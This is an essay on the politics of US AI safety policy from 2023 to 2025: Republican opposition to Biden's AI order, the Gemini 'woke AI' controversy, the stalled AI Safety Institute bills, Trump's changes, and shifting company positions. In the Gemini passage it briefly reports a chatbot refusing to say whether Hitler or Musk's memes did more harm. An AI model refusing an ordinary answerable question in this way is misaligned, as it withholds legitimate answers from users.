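
In May 2023 Senator Durbin marvelled that large companies were pleading for regulation. Fourteen months later Vance treated the same pleas as a reason to hold back from regulating. This was awkward for safety advocates, because the companies' support had been one of their best arguments that the danger was real. Vance's suspicion was reasonable, but a company can profit from a warning that is also true, and he did not say how Congress should determine whether these warnings were true.

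The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #39* reports that Vance saw open models as the best defence against left-wing bias and dismissed their risks. Having many models that anyone can alter helps prevent a few companies in San Francisco from deciding what everyone's chatbot may say, but it also raises the risk that someone will use one to make a biological weapon, a danger Vance ranked well below the first.

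Vance had mixed views on regulation. The Center for AI Safety noted his praise for Lina Khan, who had pursued the largest technology companies as chair of the Federal Trade Commission, and concluded that his target was "Big Tech". Third Way adds that he had called for the break-up of Google. It also reports that he had worked for the investor Peter Thiel and that Andreessen had put money into Vance's own firm. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had also invested in the firm, which makes it harder to infer Vance's opinions from his investors.

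### The Republican case

Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, made the party's fullest argument at the same hearing. His prepared remarks, in the committee's *Attempts to Regulate the Totality of the Internet Will Hurt US Prosperity*, begin by claiming that American prosperity depends on entrepreneurs who can compete without asking officials for permission. He argued that governments have often exaggerated harms in ways that protected large, established companies from competition.

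Cruz's main evidence was the history of the internet. He said that the US and EU economies were about the same size in 1993, and that by 2024 the American one was nearly 50 per cent larger. He attributed this partly to the decision by Congress and the Clinton administration to leave the early internet alone. He argued that Biden was now copying Europe because of "hysterical, doomsday prophecies", and that America would lose its lead over China as a result. Cruz also objected to official talk of bias, misinformation and discrimination in AI, which he called code for "speech police".

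Cruz supported some laws on AI. He had written the Take It Down Act with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, to punish people who publish fake pornographic images of real people and to make platforms remove the images. He held it up as an example of the right method, identifying a specific harm and writing a law to address it.

Other advocates added economic arguments. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a congressional committee in June 2024 that AI could significantly raise annual growth (Thierer, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance*). On that view, each year of delay sacrifices a large amount of growth without anyone seeing the loss. The conservative group Americans for Prosperity attacked Altman's licensing plan in *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products*. It argued that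 compliance costs would hold back competitors and let China catch up, and that a licence for AI was a "backhanded attempt to license speech".

Cruz's comparison with Europe proves little by itself, since the US and European economies differ in many ways besides internet policy. His approach of writing a specific law for each harm is more persuasive. It works well for fake pornography, because the harm already exists and victims can describe it, but it is poorly suited to mass-casualty misuse, since Congress would presumably want to act before the first case.

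### Objections to an order without Congress

Conservatives disliked both the content of Biden's AI policy and his use of executive power to make it. In the R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, Thierer called the platform "an unsurprising backlash" and said the White House should not have tried to make AI law "by executive decree". Critics also accused Biden of abusing the Defense Production Act to demand regular reports from makers of commercial software.

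The complaint has some force, because Congress had never voted on whether AI developers should report to the government, and a president who reads an old defence law broadly sets an example for the next president. Biden's defenders replied that Congress had left a gap. In *The AI Dangers of a Second Trump Presidency* (July 2024), Alondra Nelson and Ami Fields-Meyer, who had both advised the Biden White House on technology, wrote that the administration had acted "in want of leadership from Congress".

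The complaint about procedure does little to explain the party's turn, though. Trump talked about censorship at his rally, and the party complained in its platform about innovation and left-wing ideas. Neither objected that a president had acted alone. The Center for AI Safety reported that by July 2024, Trump's allies were privately drafting their own executive order on AI.

### How "safety" came to mean "woke AI"

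Researchers first used "AI safety" to refer to the fear that an advanced system might pursue its own goals and destroy civilisation. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield*, from June 2024, describes how the term gained other meanings. Ethics specialists worried about programs that might deny someone a loan or a job because of their race or sex. After the release of ChatGPT, companies added "guardrails", adjustments meant to stop chatbots from repeating lies and abuse they had learned from the internet.

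AI companies use much the same methods to stop a model from giving instructions for making a weapon as they do to stop it from telling an offensive joke. Someone who thought the jokes were none of the company's business could easily come to distrust AI safety work as a whole.

Google gave these people their best example in February 2024. It had tried to reduce bias in its Gemini chatbot's image generator and overdone it. Users who asked for America's founding fathers got pictures of Black, Asian and Native American men in eighteenth-century clothes, as The New York Sun's *After a Campaign Against DEI, Trump Administration and Allies Turn Their Attention* describes. Google apologised and temporarily switched the feature off, and some critics called for its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to resign (Kahn 2024, *What Google’s ‘woke’ AI image controversy says about AI*).

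Conservative writers saw a problem larger than one botched product. In *Google's Woke Gemini AI Underscores Threat of Big Tech Information Gatekeepers*, Stepman (2024) took the Gemini affair as proof of the power of "information gatekeepers" and compared it to the Bud Light beer boycott. Reason (2024) quoted Andreessen's warning that the "draconian censorship and deliberate bias" in commercial AI was "just the start".

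In June, Vance and two other Republican senators, Cynthia Lummis and Mike Lee, wrote to Google to ask how it had developed Gemini and what it was doing to prevent political bias. *Lummis, Lee and Vance Demand Answers from Google Over Woke Gemini AI* (2024), from the Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, gives examples beyond pictures, including Gemini's refusal to say whether Adolf Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had done more harm to society.

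The senators had a fair complaint about a bad product, but it was irrelevant to whether the government should test if models could help terrorists. Musk's conduct shows that the two issues can be separated. Axios described him as leading the effort to redefine AI safety as removing guardrails on speech, yet he signed a 2023 call to pause the training of powerful models and supported SB 1047 in August 2024.

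Democrats had also linked AI safety with social policy. Biden put his reporting rules for frontier models in the same order as his policies on civil rights and employment. By July 2024, the order had led to guidance on how agencies used AI in areas such as government benefits, and to a rule against discrimination in health programmes (Defense One, 2024). In defending the order, Nelson and Fields-Meyer praised it in a single sentence for tackling both unfair screening of tenants and the engineering of dangerous biological materials. They described support for workers and civil rights as tenets of American AI policy.

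They had good reason to put it that way, because unfair screening was already hurting people and many supporters of regulation in 2023 cared about little else. But a Republican who wanted AI tested for biological weapons risks and disliked the rest had no separate policy to support.

The Gemini scandal can only partly explain why AI safety became a partisan issue, because Trump made his promise about censorship more than two months earlier. Google's mistake gave Republicans a memorable example of a complaint they already had.

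### Andreessen and Horowitz turn to Trump

Andreessen had been arguing against licences for AI since June 2023. That September another investor, Elad Gil, argued that early regulation would drive the work abroad and favour the largest companies, even though he thought AI might threaten humanity over the coming decades (Fortune, 2023). Both wrote before Biden signed his order.

In December 2023, Andreessen's business partner, Ben Horowitz, announced that their venture capital firm would support "techno-optimist" candidates. Karpf (2024), a critic of the firm, reports in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* that it gave nearly $50 million to political committees over the next seven months, mostly to one that represents the cryptocurrency industry.

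On 5 July 2024 Andreessen and Horowitz published *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), a manifesto on behalf of start-ups, which they called "Little Tech". They repeated Andreessen's charge of regulatory capture and argued that American power depends on start-ups. They promised to judge politicians only by their stance on start-ups, regardless of party. Eleven days later they endorsed Trump on their podcast, in *Trump Vs. Biden* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024).

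Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave three reasons for endorsing Trump (Hetzner, 2024, *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*). Andreessen called a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains "the final straw". Both men also thought that Biden's regulators were trying to crush cryptocurrency. On AI, Andreessen said that Biden's 2023 executive order would create "an OPEC of AI", a cartel like that of the oil exporters. He also recalled officials telling him that the government had once classified whole areas of physics and could do the same to mathematics.

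That last story is Andreessen's own account of a conversation, and it would alarm anyone who works in the field. But he described the order inaccurately. Under the order, owners of large computing clusters only had to report them, and the thresholds were far above what an ordinary start-up could afford.

The partners were influential. Fortune (2024), citing the research group OpenSecrets, placed them among the ten biggest donors of the 2024 election cycle, and Third Way says Andreessen lobbied for Vance's selection. But they endorsed Trump eight days after the party approved its platform and seven months after the rally in Iowa, so their endorsement can't have turned him against the order. They brought money, and they gave Republicans a case against regulation that did not sound like a defence of big business.

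### The effective altruism controversy

Members of the effective altruism movement try to use evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers. Many have concluded that reducing catastrophic risks from AI is among the best things a person can do. Some very rich people agree, and in October 2023, shortly before Biden signed his order, reporters began to look at where their money went.

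Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mostly by a co-founder of Facebook, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Politico warned that the network was pushing officials to prioritize the risk of an AI apocalypse, which might crowd out other concerns and help the leading AI companies, some of which had ties to the same donors. In Fortune, Lazzaro (2023) called the influence covert.

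This began as a complaint about corporate power and neglected present-day harms, which people on the left could make as easily as anyone. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, made it partisan by retelling it as a story about a "left-wing billionaire-backed" organisation. A later Washington Examiner article, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, quoted Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, who saw a conflict of interest in fellows working on policies that mattered to their funder. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which ran the fellowships, replied that it did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their beliefs.

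Stretton's concern was legitimate regardless of what the fellows believed, because outsiders were paying people who helped write policy. It is much harder to show that the controversy influenced the Republican Party. The platform does not mention effective altruism, and neither Cruz nor Vance brought it up at the July hearing. At most, the controversy added to a suspicion that both men expressed in other words. Cruz complained that some people writing official guidance on AI had recently worked for the companies they wanted to regulate.

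### Competition with China

Republicans cited competition with China in almost every argument against regulation. Cruz, Andreessen and Americans for Prosperity all warned that American rules would help Chinese companies catch up. Trump's allies were drafting an executive order that would have launched a series of "Manhattan Projects" for military technology and ordered a review of "burdensome regulations". After the election, Thierer told The Washington Times (2024) that he expected the new administration to emphasise AI even more as an advantage over China.

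Democrats worried about China too. Trump restricted exports of advanced chips to the country in 2020, and Biden went further in 2022 and 2023. The Washington Examiner's *Feds’ approach to AI could change significantly in the next Trump administration*, written after the election, describes China as one of the few subjects on which the parties still agreed.

Both parties feared China, so that fear cannot explain why they split over AI safety. It could also justify either less regulation or more. A government worried about China might lift rules so that its own companies move faster, or it might require them to protect their model weights from Chinese spies. Biden's order made companies report on how they protected their weights, and the Trump allies who wanted fewer regulations also planned to secure AI systems against foreign adversaries. But Republicans who already disliked the order could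 cite China as a reason to oppose it, and Democrats found that argument hard to dismiss.

### Did Biden's order cause the split?

In the R Street Institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order*, Thierer says the order "quickly politicized this issue and derailed the bipartisan momentum for legislative action". He thinks Biden should have worked with Congress first.

There was some momentum for regulation. In July 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley held a joint hearing on how to regulate AI, recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). The Brennan Center's *Senate AI Hearings Highlight Increased Need for Regulation* describes lawmakers and witnesses supporting regulation before two Senate committees that September, around the time of Schumer's forum. Trump's promise came soon after the order.

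Thierer is right that the order gave Republicans something to campaign against, but he overstates what was lost. Congress had no agreed bill for Biden to derail, and Schumer had said there was no consensus on licensing or testing. The parties also kept working together after Biden signed the order. In February 2024 the Republican speaker and the Democratic leader of the House set up a task force on AI with twelve members from each party. At the July hearing Klobuchar was still promoting a bill she had written with John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, to have the Commerce Department set minimum testing standards for the riskiest civilian uses of AI.

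The policy writer Dean Ball gave a different explanation after the election, in Hyperdimensional's *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*. He argued that Republicans were not hostile to work on catastrophic risk and might even handle it better than Democrats. He blamed the Biden administration for using every policy to pursue all its other goals at once. His main example was NIST's voluntary framework on AI risk, which discusses systemic bias and advises developers to consult environmental groups, among many others. Ball wrote that this approach had already turned many Republicans against AI safety, and that some of them wanted to abolish the AI Safety Institute.

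Thierer and Ball both blame Biden, but their arguments imply different remedies. If Thierer is right, even a short order about biological weapons would have caused trouble because Congress had not approved it, whereas Ball's argument implies that a short order might have survived.

A more cynical explanation is that Republicans would have opposed any AI policy Biden introduced. This fits with how quickly Trump made his promise and how little detail the platform gave. An election was coming, and a party out of power usually promises to undo what the president has done.

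However, the content of a policy also mattered, and Republicans objected to similar ideas when they did not come from Biden. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House committee responsible for the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024, championed the bill, but Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, had its language on AI and civil rights removed, according to Axios (2024). Cruz attacked the bill at the July hearing for giving too much power to unelected officials and for regulating algorithms "under the guise of civil rights". Republicans made the same complaints about Biden's order. By contrast, Biden's restrictions on chip exports, which followed Trump's own, did not provoke the same opposition.

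This supports Ball, but his claim is narrower than it first appears. He called catastrophic risk "a scientific concern, not a cause for imminent strict regulation" and hoped that Republicans would hire good technical staff and work with the companies. He did not predict that Republicans would accept legal duties for developers.

Trump's decisions in office were split in the same way. He revoked the whole 2023 order on his first day, according to Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026), including the reporting rules for frontier models, which had nothing to do with diversity or civil rights. Yet his administration kept the AI Safety Institute under a new name. Republicans were therefore not determined to erase everything Biden did on AI, but they also seem to have objected to more than left-wing ideas, since they could have written the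 reporting rules into a new order.

A narrower order would probably have kept more Republicans open to voluntary testing by the government, but it would have been unlikely to win the party over to the licences Altman had asked for. In May 2023, Kennedy had doubted the case for a review before release, and Andreessen was attacking the whole idea a month later, before Biden had signed any order.

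## What cooperation was never written into law before the government changed?

In 2024 Congress considered the kind of narrow AI policy that might have kept Republican support. Members of both parties sponsored bills to establish the AI Safety Institute in law, and the largest AI companies supported the idea. Two committees approved such bills by voice vote, but neither the full House nor the full Senate voted on them. When Trump took office in January 2025, the government's cooperation with frontier labs still depended on a presidential order and on two agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in August 2024.

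### The testing agreements of August 2024

The institute announced the agreements on 29 August 2024, the day SB 1047 cleared the California legislature. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research, Testing* describes a memorandum of understanding with each company, under which the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. Government and company researchers would work together to measure what the models could do, judge the risks and find ways to reduce them. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

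The memoranda that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the U.S. AI Safety Institute went further than the 2023 commitments, which let companies pick their own outside testers. But NIST's announcement mentions no score that a model had to reach and no power to delay a release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding. They recorded what each side intended to do, and neither could force the other to continue. OpenAI could have withheld its next model, or the government could have stopped testing, without breaking any law.

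Altman welcomed the agreement and wrote that it was important for testing to happen "at the national level", SC Media reported. Eight days earlier, Kwon had made much the same argument against SB 1047. The timing was convenient for OpenAI, but the company did give federal officials the access its argument implied they should have.

In October, a Biden administration national security memo made the institute the government's main contact for voluntary testing of frontier models. The Center for AI Policy pointed out that the institute was taking on this work with limited resources and without formal authorisation from Congress.

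### The Senate roadmap and the bills that followed

Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Young, the four senators behind the September 2023 forum, published a 31-page roadmap on 15 May 2024, after nine forums with more than 150 experts. According to *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024), the senators wanted Congress to fund the AI Safety Institute and NIST's testing facilities. They asked committees to consider whether the law on liability for AI harms needed to be clearer. They also wanted committees to define artificial general intelligence better, assess its likelihood and risks, and then work out a policy on it.

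The senators, two of them Republicans, also proposed a framework for deciding when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as it does with nuclear weapons data. Andreessen later cited talk of a similar idea, classifying AI research, as a reason to oppose Biden.

A year after Altman's testimony, licensing was not among the priorities that Miller and colleagues list. Schumer had decided against one comprehensive law and left the committees to write separate bills. The Senate Commerce Committee approved ten AI measures on 31 July (DLA Piper, *Major AI legislation advances in Senate*, 2024). The House Science Committee approved nine on 11 September, all by bipartisan voice votes (Center for AI Policy, *CAIP Welcomes Useful AI Bills From House SS&T Committee*, 2024). Two weeks later, the House committee added one on incident reporting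 (Axios, 2024). The table lists the measures that mattered most for severe risks.

| Bill | What it would have done | Last committee vote |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Put the AI Safety Institute into law and test models with the national laboratories | Senate, 31 July |
| AI Advancement and Reliability Act | Put a similar body into law under a different name | House, 11 September |
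| VET AI Act | Have NIST develop guidelines for certifying independent evaluators | Senate, 31 July |
| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act | Require more transparency and accountability for the highest-impact uses of AI | Senate, 31 July |
| Nucleic Acid Screening for Biosecurity Act | Promote standards for screening people who buy synthetic DNA | House, 11 September |
| AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act | Support voluntary reporting of AI safety and security incidents | House, 25 September |

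Altman had asked for licences, safety standards and independent audits. The VET Act was a cautious step towards audits, and the first two bills would have helped NIST develop voluntary standards. None of the six bills would have required companies to get permission before releasing a frontier model.

### Two designs for a permanent institute

Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, and Todd Young led the Senate's bill on the institute. Its other early sponsors included the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Roger Wicker, and the committee passed it by voice vote, according to the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, both from California, sponsored the House bill. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among that bill's supporters.

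The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 call for a pause in AI training, compared the two bills clause by clause in its *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024). According to the table, the Senate bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute within 90 days and let it appoint 30 staff under a hiring power lasting until 2035. The bill also provided for a testing programme with the national laboratories to look for dangers such as autonomous cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Developers could volunteer their models for the programme, which would end after seven years.

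Obernolte and Lieu's smaller bill allowed for 15 appointments until 2029 and would have expired after six years. It called the body the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, so House Republicans and Democrats had agreed to drop "safety" from the name months before Trump won the election.

Neither bill gave the institute any enforcement power. The House version also barred federal and state governments from regulating a company with information it had given NIST. The Future of Life Institute called this "highly risky" because officials might learn of an urgent danger and be unable to act on it. There is a reasonable case for some protection, since a company that can refuse to share a model probably will if the results might be used against it. But protection that applies even when testers find something dangerous defeats much of the purpose of testing.

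Funding was the other weakness. NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* reports that the institute was running on $10 million that Congress had provided in March 2024. The House bill authorised the same amount for the 2025 financial year, and the Senate bill named no figure. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress must provide the money in a separate law. Bill Foster, a Democrat on the House AI task force, told NOTUS that a bill was "just noise" without more money.

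### An appeal from both sides of the SB 1047 fight

On 21 October 2024, more than 60 companies, trade groups, universities and nonprofits asked the leaders of Congress to write the AI Safety Institute into law before the end of the year. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, headed the list. The other signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, as well as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, both sponsors of SB 1047. Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed that bill, which Newsom vetoed three weeks before the letter.

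The letter from ITI and ARI (2024) endorsed both bills and asked Congress for resources for research and "pre-deployment testing and evaluation". Its main arguments were about American leadership. The signatories warned that other countries were founding their own institutes and might end up writing the rules.

This request is better evidence of agreement than the raised hands at Schumer's forum, because the signatories named two bills and set a deadline. Open-source developers such as Hugging Face and EleutherAI also signed, although they had worried about SB 1047. But the agreement was easy to join, because the companies were asking the government to spend public money on a service they could decline to use, and neither bill would have made them liable for anything.

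### Cruz's objections

Cruz opposed the Senate bill anyway. In his opening statement on 31 July, which the Senate Commerce Committee published, he said the existential dangers of AI were "all theoretical". He accused AI companies of regulatory capture, saying they exaggerated those dangers, placed former employees in government to write the rules, and then applauded when officials created a new bureaucracy.

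He tried to remove the section that would establish the institute. According to Axios (2024), he also proposed replacing the bill with a ten-year ban on Biden's AI order, Biden's "AI Bill of Rights" or anything similar, and no other senator supported him. DLA Piper reported that his amendments failed, but some did pass. The newsletter Transformer describes one directing the president to forbid federal agencies from saying, among other things, that AI should be "designed in an equitable way".

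Another of his successful amendments barred outside fellows, consultants and contractors working for agencies under the bill from performing "any inherently governmental function" and required the government to audit them every year. The Future of Life Institute feared that this would deter the experts the testing programme needed. By the summer of 2024, the bill therefore addressed the same conflict of interest that critics had seen in the fellowships funded by Open Philanthropy.

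Cruz's argument about regulatory capture was weak because the bill gave the institute no rules to enforce. MeriTalk reported that Cantwell stressed the institute was developing "voluntary guidelines and tests". But customers and courts can come to expect companies to follow voluntary standards, and large companies have more staff to send to the meetings where people write them. A different amendment, from Young, would have let a new foundation accept private donations for NIST's work, and the Future of Life Institute similarly feared that corporate donors might gain influence over the AI institute.

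The vote is also mixed evidence for Dean Ball's argument that Republicans objected mainly to the social policies Biden had attached to AI safety. This bill was voluntary, and the committee had added a ban on much of the language conservatives disliked. Young, Blackburn and Wicker backed it, which supports Ball's argument, but Cruz still considered it an extension of Biden's approach. Young told Axios in December that he would happily rename the bill, and that nobody had ever offered "a substantive objection to it".

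### What happened after the election

Supporters had counted on the weeks between the election and the new Congress. On the day of the committee vote, Tony Samp of DLA Piper told Axios (2024) that November and December had "always been the window" for a compromise on AI. Congress often passes leftover bills in those months by attaching them to the must-pass annual defence act or a spending bill. The Commerce Committee had planned to take up the institute bill in May but pulled it from the agenda, so by the time it voted, little time was left to pass the bill any other way.

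The plan could work only if Republicans still had a reason to bargain after the election, but they won the Senate and kept the House. In mid-November, Axios (2024) noted that Republicans could now wait until they had control, and that Democrats' top priority was confirming Biden's judges. Obernolte was still "highly confident" that at least part of his bill would advance, and Rounds had just signed on to the Senate version.

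Axios (2024) reported that the defence bill came out on 7 December without the AI package that Schumer and Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, had been negotiating. Schumer said that he and Johnson had agreed to pass AI legislation before the end of the year, but that Senate Republicans backed out after the election. He had an interest in blaming the other party. Axios' own reporting suggests that only a few Republican senators were responsible, including Cruz, who was about to chair the Commerce Committee.

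The last chance for legislation was a spending package. The version that leaders released on 17 December included Cruz's Take It Down Act but no other bills to regulate AI and no additional money for NIST (Axios, 2024). The Senate bill on the institute went onto the chamber's calendar the next day, and FastDemocracy's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) records no later action. Obernolte's bill never got past committee (The Lobby, *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024*, 2024).

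Congress did pass some AI provisions that week, in the defence act. The law firm Mintz (2024) called them the first, and probably the only, AI provisions of that two-year Congress. They required defence agencies to start pilot programmes and other projects for using AI, but did little to regulate it. Kraus (2026) found in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since ChatGPT's release had come through the annual defence bill.

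### The House report

Also on 17 December, the House task force led by Obernolte and Lieu published its report, more than 250 pages long. The task force backed federal research and better ways of evaluating AI, and wanted existing regulators to handle the risks in their own industries. It did not recommend restrictions on open models, and proposed a study of state and federal AI laws instead of settling which should prevail. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) describes the report as a starting point for policy in the next Congress.

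*Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) shows that readers of the report were still far apart. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation, praised the task force for putting demonstrable harms ahead of speculative ones. Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, objected that responding to harms after they occur would not keep people safe. Alondra Nelson, the former Biden adviser, saw some promise of bipartisan consensus a year earlier and thought "much more should have been done" to turn it into legislation.

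Nelson was right that Congress could have done more with the support it had. But the two reports took up much of the time, and both could be written without choosing between Chilson's and Fazlullah's positions. Members could agree that AI needed testing without agreeing on what should happen when a model failed.

### What Trump cancelled and what he kept

Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, along with dozens of Biden's other actions, ending the only binding federal duty on frontier developers to report on their models. Three days later he signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, which made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy. It required officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind anything that conflicted with that aim. It also called for AI systems free of "ideological bias", in keeping with his complaints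 about censorship.

Elizabeth Kelly, the AI Safety Institute's first director, left in early February. On 11 February Vance, by then vice-president, told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and repeated his suspicion of large companies that ask for safety rules. He also said that some safety concerns remained valid. The United States then declined to sign the summit's joint declaration.

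Despite that speech, the administration kept the institute open. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, but he kept the centre inside NIST and made it the industry's main point of contact for testing. He told it to make voluntary agreements with developers, evaluate models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, assess foreign AI systems, and resist foreign rules that burdened American companies.

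The testing agreements also continued after the reporting duty ended, although the government could enforce only the reporting duty. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic described ongoing work with CAISI. OpenAI said that the centre's researchers had found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and that the company had fixed them within a day.

One explanation is that voluntary testing continued because it suited both the companies and the administration. Companies learned about flaws from government specialists without accepting new obligations, and the administration learned what American and Chinese models could do. Reporting, by contrast, was a requirement that Biden had imposed and Trump had campaigned against.

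### Would a law have protected more?

A president can cancel an executive order with a signature, but needs Congress to repeal a law. If the Senate bill had passed, NIST would have had a legal duty to run an AI Safety Institute, and Lutnick could not have renamed it on his own. A legal basis might also have helped the institute recruit and keep staff during a change of government.

But a law does not guarantee that an agency will do its job. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau by statute in 2010, and in February 2025 its acting director ordered employees to stop almost all their work. The statute still gave employees and consumer groups grounds to sue, and their lawsuits slowed the cuts. The AI bills would have given the institute's defenders weaker grounds to sue, because both left testing voluntary and the House bill authorised money for only one year. A hostile administration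 could probably have complied by keeping a handful of people at NIST to write technical guidelines.

Participation in the programme would also have remained voluntary under either bill, so OpenAI and Anthropic could have left and other developers could have declined to join.

The bills would mostly have protected the institute, which Trump kept in some form anyway. The duty to report ended in January 2025, and none of the six bills in the table would have preserved it for developers of frontier models. To save it, Congress would have had to put that part of Biden's order into law during 2024. Such a bill could have been short, and it would have covered information that companies were already supposed to provide. But it would have needed Republican votes for part of an order the party had promised to repeal, and Cruz blocked even the voluntary bills.

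## What did the companies ask for after the 2024 election?

Three days after taking office, Trump told his officials to write an AI Action Plan, and in February 2025 the White House asked the public what should go into it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic replied in March. In June 2023, the same companies had answered a Commerce Department agency's similar request for comment on how government could hold AI developers accountable. These written answers are easier to compare than testimony, in which a witness has to respond to whatever a senator asks. The table shows what each company asked for on frontier models.

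| Company | June 2023 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Registration and licences for the most capable future models | A voluntary partnership with the federal government, and protection from state safety laws |
| Google | Existing regulators, advised by NIST, and no new AI agency | Voluntary federal evaluations, and a federal override of state laws |
| Anthropic | Compulsory outside red-teaming before release, and a confidential register of large training runs | More government capacity to test models, and compulsory testing if evidence of critical risks appears |

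### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI changed the most. Its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) supported licensing for future generations of the most capable models. It suggested that licence-holders might have to assess risks before deployment and adopt the best available security, and that government could also license the suppliers of computing power. Altman was therefore stating company policy, not improvising, when he proposed licensing to the Senate a month earlier.

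Chris Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, signed the company's submission to the Trump White House. His section on regulation, headed "Preemption" (the term for a federal law or order that overrides state laws on the same matter), leaves out licences. Lehane proposed that companies work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis" and share what they learned about their models. In return, they would get an easier path to government contracts, protection for the information they shared, and relief from state rules on frontier model security. His example of such a rule was the vetoed SB 1047.

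OpenAI had gone from proposing licences to asking for rewards for cooperation. Lehane still wanted federal experts to test models and help write standards for guarding against national security risks, perhaps through a "reimagined" AI Safety Institute. Lutnick renamed the institute that June, and the new centre had much of the role Lehane described, so OpenAI had either persuaded the administration or guessed well what it would accept.

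Google had less to retract, because in 2023 it had wanted existing agencies to regulate AI in their own fields, with NIST advising them, and had opposed what it called a "Department of AI", according to the Washington Examiner's *A ‘Department of AI’?* Microsoft had sided with OpenAI in favour of a new agency and licences.

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) takes the same view of regulation but is much blunter about safety. Google complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" for too long, and welcomed the new administration's change of direction. It wanted Congress to override state laws on frontier models. It also argued that developers should not be responsible when customers misuse their models, and that governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on their development.

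Google suggested that a developer's home government could test its most capable models, and that other countries would then accept the results. Google would not have to repeat the tests in every market, and the American testers would have a purpose that a Republican administration might like.

### Anthropic's smaller retreat

Anthropic also asked for less than it had in 2023. In *Charting a path to AI accountability*, it had proposed requiring outside red-teaming before an advanced model could be released. It had also proposed that developers be required to halt deployment and notify regulators if a model crossed a risk threshold and its safeguards were too weak.

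In its March 2025 submission, Anthropic (2025) wrote that the law should require developers to test for critical national security risks "if there is evidence" that AI systems pose them. It argued that the government first needed the ability to gather that evidence, and asked Trump to preserve the AI Safety Institute and build on its testing agreements. As evidence of such risks, it reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed a worrying improvement in its ability to help with parts of biological weapons development. Its main recommendations did not include overriding state laws.

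The election can't fully explain this retreat, because Anthropic was already asking California in July 2024 to let developers decide what went into their safety plans.

All three companies also adopted the new administration's language. Lehane opened by quoting Trump's order, Google borrowed Vance's phrase about catching "lightning in a bottle", and Anthropic promised to strengthen American "dominance" and praised Trump's energy policy.

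The companies disagreed most openly about selling chips abroad, one of the differences described in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025). Anthropic wanted tighter controls. It asked the administration to restrict the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for sale to China within the existing rules. Buyers in many other countries could then order up to about $40 million of advanced chips without review, and Anthropic wanted to lower that limit. Google complained that Biden's last export rule put too much of a burden on American cloud companies like itself. OpenAI wanted to keep the rule's ranking of countries but move more of them into the top group.

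### Altman returns to the Senate

Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025, almost two years after he had asked another committee for AI licensing. Cruz, now the chair, described SB 1047 as a plan for a "California DMV for AI model registration" that had been "overwhelmingly defeated", although both houses of the legislature had passed it by wide margins. Cruz then asked how harmful it would be for America to create a "heavy-handed prior approval" process like Europe's.

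Asked about approval requirements, Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous." He said he was nervous about anyone setting standards too early, and preferred that the industry develop them and a government body adopt them afterwards. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, agreed that the country had to be very careful about approval requirements, which meant that Microsoft had also turned away from licences.

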